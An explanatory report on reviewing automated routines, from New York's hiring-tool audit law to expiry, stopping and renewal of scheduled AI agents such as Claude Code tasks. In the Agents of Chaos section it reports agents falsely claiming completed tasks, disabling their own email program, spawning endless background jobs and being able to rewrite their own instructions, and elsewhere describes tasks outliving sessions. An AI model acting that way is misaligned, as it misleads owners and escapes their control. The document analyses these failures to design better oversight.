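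In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Some of these may have an explanation, but the difference is too large to inspire confidence in the department's checks.

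The department relied largely on complaints, and received only two in the law's first two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about automated hiring tools, staff misdirected three-quarters of the calls, so people who wanted to complain might not have got through. More fundamentally, rejected candidates seldom know that a tool caused their rejection, so the low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers are obeying the law.

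### Continued purpose or continued performance

The following table compares the rules as they stand in December 2026, with the AI Act's duties as they will apply later:

| Rule | What starts a review | Who reviews | What must stop | If nobody acts | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank guidance | The bank's own schedule, or changed conditions | Independent experts | Nothing automatically | Model continues | Performance, with some advice on fitness for purpose |
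| RTS 6 | Each year, plus live alerts | Risk managers, auditors and senior managers | Orders, when the firm uses its kill function | Trading continues, in breach of the law | Performance and controls |
| M-25-21 | The agency's schedule, or a changed system or setting | Agency staff, with an independent reviewer | High-impact AI without the minimum practices | AI continues unless the agency enforces the duty | Both, but only missing practices require a stop |
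| Canada's Directive | The department's schedule, or changed functions or scope | The department, with outside experts for most levels | Nothing automatically | System continues | Both |
| EU AI Act | Monitoring, or a sign of risk | Deployer and supplier | High-risk AI that may endanger health, safety or rights | System continues, in breach of the law | Performance and harm |
| Local Law 144 | Each year | Independent auditor | A tool without a recent audit | Legal right to use the tool ends | Bias |

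Of these rules, only Canada's Directive and M-25-21 clearly require an organisation to explain why it uses a system and to revisit that explanation later. Neither makes the loss of that reason a ground for stopping the system. The rules that do require a stop apply when a document or practice is missing or there is a danger, all of which an outsider can establish more easily than a lack of purpose.

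Regulators have some good reasons to avoid judging whether a routine is still useful. A bank knows more than its supervisor about which models it needs, and it usually pays for running a useless one. If officials could order a firm to retire any routine that seemed pointless, they would sometimes be wrong, and firms might write elaborate justifications to avoid that risk. This argument is much weaker when a routine harms someone other than its owner. A rejected job candidate or a family that loses a benefit cannot retire the routine, and its owner may have little reason to review it.

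For routines of this second kind, a law could combine the questions about purpose from Canada's rules with the independent reviewer from M-25-21. Like Local Law 144, it could prohibit use of the system unless someone had answered those questions in the past year. The regulator would only have to decide whether the owner had given specific reasons, with evidence that a critic could check, not whether the reasons were good. Essential services would need a fallback or a short extension so that a late form did not stop people's payments.

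Such a law would still need better enforcement than New York's. An employer's software will keep ranking candidates after its audit has expired unless the law also requires the supplier to make the tool check the date, as browsers do when they warn users about expired certificates.

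## AI agents that run on a schedule

Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, already has a date check of this kind. It can repeat a task at intervals while a session is open, and it deletes the task after a fixed number of days. Claude Code runs an *AI agent*, a program in which a language model plans and takes actions over many steps, such as editing files, running commands or sending messages.

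### A prompt, permissions and a timer

Anthropic's *Automate work with scheduled tasks* describes agents that run in the cloud. The user saves a prompt, chooses which code repositories the agent may work on, and adds connectors, which give it access to services such as the team's chat. A run can start at a set time, when another program triggers it, or when something happens in a repository, such as a colleague proposing a change. According to Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule*, cloud tasks run without asking for permission along the way. Nobody has to watch, and the user's computer can be off.

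Anthropic gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports every weeknight. It reads the new reports, labels them, assigns each to an engineer according to the part of the code involved, and posts a summary for the morning. Suppose a company sets this up because it has no support lead. Six months later it hires one, who talks to customers and assigns the reports by hand each afternoon. The agent still runs at night and reassigns some of them. It starts on time, runs without errors, and posts its usual summary. The engineers may think the support lead keeps changing the assignments.

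A report of success can mean several things, and most of them have no bearing on whether the task should still run:

| Evidence | What it establishes | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The run finished without an error | The software worked | The agent may have done the wrong thing |
| The agent's summary lists 12 reports assigned | The agent's own account of its work | The tracker may not match the summary |
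| A separate check finds all 12 with the engineers the prompt specifies | The agent followed its instructions | Somebody else may already be doing the job |
| Engineers and the support lead still rely on the assignments | The task is useful | It may cost more than it is worth |

An agent's flexibility can make it harder to notice that a scheduled task is no longer needed. If a company renamed its bug categories, a simple script might crash, and somebody would investigate and perhaps discover that nobody needed it. An agent may work out the new names and keep running. This helps when people still need the task, but when they don't, it removes a chance for someone to notice.

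A scheduled agent's failures can go unnoticed even when they are logged. *Day 28｜交給 Claude 每天自動跑，怎麼確認它真的做完？*, by the programmer Marcus (2026), describes a scheduled Claude job that was supposed to check the health of a project every morning. From 11 July 2026 it failed every day for about three weeks because Windows misread the characters in the script and Claude received what amounted to an empty prompt. The log recorded each failure correctly, but nobody read it, and Marcus went on believing that the job was in daily use. This job was broken rather than obsolete, but an obsolete task could probably run unnoticed for much longer, because its log might show no failures at all.

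### Loops in *Agents of Chaos*

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) let twenty AI researchers interact with a group of agents for two weeks and encouraged the researchers to try to break them. The agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to a computer's tools, a long-term memory and a scheduler. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the agents communicated by email and on the chat service Discord. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

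The fourth of the study's eleven case studies concerns agents that waste resources by looping. Researchers tried four times to induce loops. One exchange lasted at least nine days, and agents created background jobs with no end condition, which run until somebody finds them or the machine stops. A scheduler could prevent this by refusing to create any recurring job without an end date.

The study is exploratory and gives no failure rate. The researchers were looking for weaknesses, and Shapira and colleagues point out that one concrete example is often enough to demonstrate one. Four attempts by people who wanted a loop cannot show how often an ordinary user would get one by accident. The agents were also poor examples of scheduled automation because scheduled jobs often failed to start, people initiated most of the agents' actions, and the agents usually asked for detailed instructions even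 when told to act on their own. Anthropic has since released newer models.

By default, OpenClaw uses a "heartbeat" to wake the agent every 30 minutes to go through a checklist. If nothing needs attention, the agent replies with a short all-clear, which the software hides from the owner. This avoids 48 pointless messages a day, but an owner who hears nothing cannot tell whether nothing needs attention, the checklist is out of date or the heartbeat has stopped. A weekly message giving the number of checks and the date a person last edited the checklist would let the owner tell these cases apart.

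### How Claude Code's tasks expire

Recurring tasks in a Claude Code session run one last time when they reach their time limit and then delete themselves. Anthropic says this limits how long a forgotten loop can run. The limit was three days at launch in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic turns Claude Code into a background worker with local scheduled tasks*, and by 15 April the *Claude Code Digest* (2026) listed it as seven. oaoage's *Claude Code の版ごとの変更点（日本語）*, an unofficial list of versions, dates a 30-day limit to version 2.1.330, released on 20 November. Zeitgeistish's *Claude Code lässt geplante Aufgaben jetzt 30 Tage laufen, statt 7* (2026) reported the same change on 1 December. Anthropic's documentation still gave seven days on 24 November, so it doesn't confirm the 30-day limit.

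The limit allows very different amounts of work depending on how often a task runs. If the session stays open and the agent is free whenever a run is due, a forgotten task can run about this many times:

| Interval | 3-day limit | 7-day limit | 30-day limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 864 | 2,016 | 8,640 |
| 1 hour | 72 | 168 | 720 |
| 1 day | 3 | 7 | 30 |

If each run cost 20 cents, a task that ran every five minutes could waste about $400 in seven days and $1,700 in 30, while a daily task would waste at most $6 over 30 days. Three days was too short for most daily tasks, and 30 days is long for one that runs every five minutes. A limit of 200 runs would suit both better, at least for controlling cost. It would end the five-minute task in under 17 hours and the daily one after 200 days. But some harm depends on time rather than the number of runs, so a task that could do serious damage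 would also need an expiry date.

Closing a session used to stop scheduled tasks more reliably. The *Claude Code Deep Dive* (2026), written in March, explains that all scheduled tasks vanished when the user closed the terminal (the window in which Claude Code runs), and that this was intentional, partly to keep forgotten tasks from running indefinitely. By November, users could move a session into the background, where its loops continued without a terminal. Resuming a closed session also restored most recurring tasks that had not expired. These features help users who lose a connection halfway through a job, but they also mean that an unwanted task may return after the user closes the window to get rid of it.

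A user who wants a task to last longer can cancel it and create it again before it expires, without giving a reason. A user could presumably also tell the agent to recreate its own task, which would defeat the limit much as an automatic keepalive commit does. The final run is harmless if the task only checks whether a build has finished, but an obsolete task that emails customers will send them one more email. The agent could instead use the final run to ask the user whether the task is still worth having.

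### Loops that the model can end

Claude Code also has *self-paced* loops, in which Claude picks a delay between one minute and one hour after each round and prints the delay with its reason. It waits briefly when a build is about to finish and longer when nothing is pending. Claude can also end the loop when the task is complete. If it doesn't, the fixed expiry still applies.

If the model neither scheduled another round nor ended the loop, Claude Code used to wake the agent once more about 20 minutes later, and ended the loop if that round did not schedule another. According to Anthropic's list of changes for 6 November 2026, the loop now ends straight away unless the user restores the old behaviour with a setting. Anthropic's documentation still described the extra wake-up on 24 November. The new rule applies expiry by default to every round, because the loop continues only if the model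 schedules another.

The loop renews if the model thinks there is more to do, but a task can lose its purpose without being completed. "Watch for new bug reports" never finishes, so completion cannot end it as it would end "Tell me when the build finishes". Claude Code's default maintenance prompt may also keep the loop going. It tells the model to continue unfinished work, look after the current proposed code change, and then, if nothing else is pending, do cleanup such as hunting for bugs. Most programs contain something to tidy, so an empty queue may not end the loop.

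Anthropic limits this default prompt so that Claude does not start new initiatives and takes irreversible actions, such as deleting files, only to continue something the earlier conversation authorised. This is sensible when the conversation is recent, but after several days the authorisation may be out of date. A programmer who agreed on Monday to delete an old folder might have found on Thursday that a colleague was using it.

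### Tasks on the desktop and in the cloud

Anthropic recommends desktop or cloud tasks for work that should outlast the session limit. Its documentation of recurring desktop tasks describes no expiry, and cloud tasks do not appear to have one comparable to the limit on session tasks. If so, the tool has the weakest protection against forgetting where tasks can last longest:

| Kind of task | What it needs to keep running | What ends it if everyone forgets it |
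|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval, in a session | The computer and the session | Expiry |
| Self-paced, in a session | The computer, the session and the model's choice to continue | The model or expiry |
| Desktop | The computer awake and the app open | Apparently nothing |
| Cloud | Neither the user's computer nor an open session | Apparently nothing |

This pattern makes sense because someone who chooses a durable task wants it to last. A compromise would be to let the user choose an end date when creating the task, and to ask on that date whether the task should continue.

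On Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, an organisation's owner can switch off cloud scheduled tasks for everyone, which stops existing tasks from running and prevents members from creating new ones. This is useful in an emergency because nobody has to find the faulty task first, but it is a poor way to retire one obsolete task because it also stops everyone else's. Nor can an owner block only the preview version or only the generally available version of the feature, since the same switch controls both. Owners may therefore hesitate to use it when the harm is moderate or uncertain.

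Desktop tasks have finer controls. A user can pause one without deleting it, see its past runs, and find out why the app skipped a run. Anthropic suggests running a new task once and choosing "always allow" for each request, so that later runs don't get stuck waiting for an answer. The user can revoke these approvals from a list, but has to remember to check it. Claude Code is stricter about letting an agent control the computer's screen and mouse. According to Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes*, version 2.1.335 made those approvals expire after two hours without use, and always within 24 hours. Approvals for scheduled tasks could also expire, but over a longer period. For example, a task could lose access to the company's email if no run had used it for a month. The task might then fail when it next needed email, so the owner would need a warning first.

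### Other scheduled agents

OpenAI's ChatGPT can also run prompts on a schedule. *ChatGPT now has a hub for scheduled tasks* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that it gained a central list of these tasks in June 2026. The list makes it easier for someone who suspects that an old task is still running to find it. Unlike an expiry date, it doesn't help someone who has forgotten the task, because they have no reason to open the list.

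Cortex Code, a coding agent from the data company Snowflake, can run tasks on a schedule. Snowflake's *Scheduled tasks* warns that a run keeps no context from earlier runs, and advises users to write each prompt as if the agent were seeing the request for the first time. Claude Code's desktop tasks also start a new session each time, but its session loops continue the same conversation.

An agent that starts each run afresh can't be misled by last month's conversation, but it also can't notice that nobody has replied to its last 30 summaries unless it can look them up. If its prompt gives instructions without a reason, the agent has no stated purpose to compare with the present facts. The most important sentence to add to the bug-sorting agent's prompt would be "We need this because we have no support lead."

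### Stopping the agent and everything it started

When an agent runs a command, the computer normally starts a separate process, called a *child process*, to carry it out. A test might start a web server, which might start further processes. If the user ends the agent, the operating system doesn't necessarily end its child processes. Some may be running in the background so the agent can do something else while they run. Jobs on other computers are even more independent, because closing a program on a laptop sends no message to a build server that is already working on that program's last request.

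Four faults that Anthropic has fixed in Claude Code show that a stop can look complete when it isn't. According to Anthropic's *Changelog*, version 2.1.251 fixed a fault that left commands running after an organisation's own server had forcibly stopped a stuck session. The other three appear in the notes that Releasebot reproduces for version 2.1.335. On Windows, most background tasks in one version of the tool kept running after the user closed the chat. The command for stopping a background session sometimes did nothing and gave no message if the service behind it had just failed. A reply that a user had stopped at a permission request could run again after the session restarted. The notes do not include the number of people affected.

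Users can also stop the wrong thing even when the software works as designed. Pressing Escape cancels a self-paced loop that is waiting for its next round, but it does not affect tasks that the user scheduled by asking Claude directly. In a background session, pressing Ctrl+C twice can disconnect the user while the loop keeps running. Each rule makes sense on its own, but a tired user could easily think that leaving a session ends its work.

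To confirm that an agent has stopped, somebody or some separate program has to check more than its window:

| What may survive | How to check |
|---|---|
| The timer | No task for this job remains on the schedule, including any the agent created |
| The current run | The session has ended and no step is waiting for approval |
| Child processes | The computer's list of running processes shows none that the agent started |
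| Work elsewhere | Build servers, cloud services and other agents have no outstanding requests from it |
| Access | A test request with the agent's old credentials fails |
| Recovery features | Nothing starts again after the software restarts |

An agent should have its own credentials, so that the organisation can cancel them without cutting off other programs. Cancelling them limits the damage if a child process keeps running after the agent is stopped, because the process may still use the computer but can no longer reach the team's code or email. Some child processes need time to finish safely, as a payroll program does.

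The absence of a run is useful evidence that a task has stopped only if someone waits long enough. A weekly task that is still active might appear to have stopped during the six days between runs. Claude Code also delays most recurring session tasks by up to 30 minutes so that many users' tasks do not all start at once. Someone who checks for an hourly task only at 10:00 might miss its run at 10:20.

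### Should an agent judge whether its task is still needed?

An agent can check at every run whether the conditions behind its task still hold, which would be too tedious for a human reviewer. The square-root rule favours very frequent reviews when each takes almost no effort. If a computer was asleep at 9 a.m., Anthropic's desktop app may run the missed task at 11 p.m. For a scheduled code review, for example, Anthropic suggests instructing the agent in the prompt to skip the review after 5 p.m. and report what was missed.

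An agent can easily check the time of day. It can also read text, so it can test conditions that a simple sensor could not, such as whether a new company policy contradicts its instructions. Judging whether its task still serves a purpose is harder. The bug-sorting agent might see many new reports every night and conclude that the company needs it more than ever, even though a new support lead has made it unnecessary. The support lead's arrival may appear only in a staff announcement that the agent has no permission to read.

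In several cases studied by Shapira and colleagues, agents reported that they had completed a task when the state of the computer showed they had not. One agent disabled its own email program to protect a secret, without reliably checking that the secret was gone. The researchers judged that their agents could carry out well-defined subtasks but could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them and hand it to a person. Deciding that a whole task has become pointless seems to need at least as much judgement. The agents could also edit their own operating instructions, so a scheduled agent with the same access could rewrite the conditions it was supposed to check. Claude Code's desktop tasks handle this better, because a task needs the user's approval each time it tries to change its own prompt or schedule.

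Few, if any, experiments from 2026 seem to directly test whether scheduled agents notice that their instructions are out of date. A good experiment would give agents a set of recurring tasks, remove the justification for half of them partway through, and count both the obsolete tasks the agents continued and the needed tasks they stopped. Some of the changes should be visible in the agents' files and others should not. The experiment should run long enough to reveal rare mistakes, because a scheduled agent has many chances to make one.

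Suppose an agent reviews itself at every run and wrongly decides once in 200 runs that a needed task is obsolete. If the errors are independent, the chance that a daily task survives a year without being wrongly stopped is:

0.995^365 ≈ 0.16

The agent therefore has an 84 per cent chance of ending a useful task at some point in the year. If it can only pause the task and ask the owner, the same error rate produces about two unnecessary questions a year, which is a minor burden as long as the owner answers. Failures to notice that a task is no longer justified are probably less independent from night to night, because a model that misses the change tonight will read much the same prompt and files tomorrow.

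The agent's opinion is therefore better as a trigger than as a renewal. It can ask for a review early, but its belief that it is still needed should not extend its own term. The prompt for the bug-sorting agent could come with a record like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Get customers' bug reports to the right engineer by morning while the company has no support lead |
| Owner | The engineering manager, by name |
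| Check before each run | The staff list shows no support lead, and no person has already assigned tonight's reports |
| If a check fails | Change nothing and ask the owner |
| Check on the agent's report | A separate program compares the summary with the tracker's own history |
| End date | 1 March 2027, unless the owner confirms that the post is still vacant |

This works only if the agent has permission to read the staff list and somebody keeps the list current. If the company calls its new employee "head of customer care", a simple search for "support lead" would miss the change, but a language model might recognise it. If the agent misses it too, the task still ends in March unless the manager wrongly confirms that the post is vacant.
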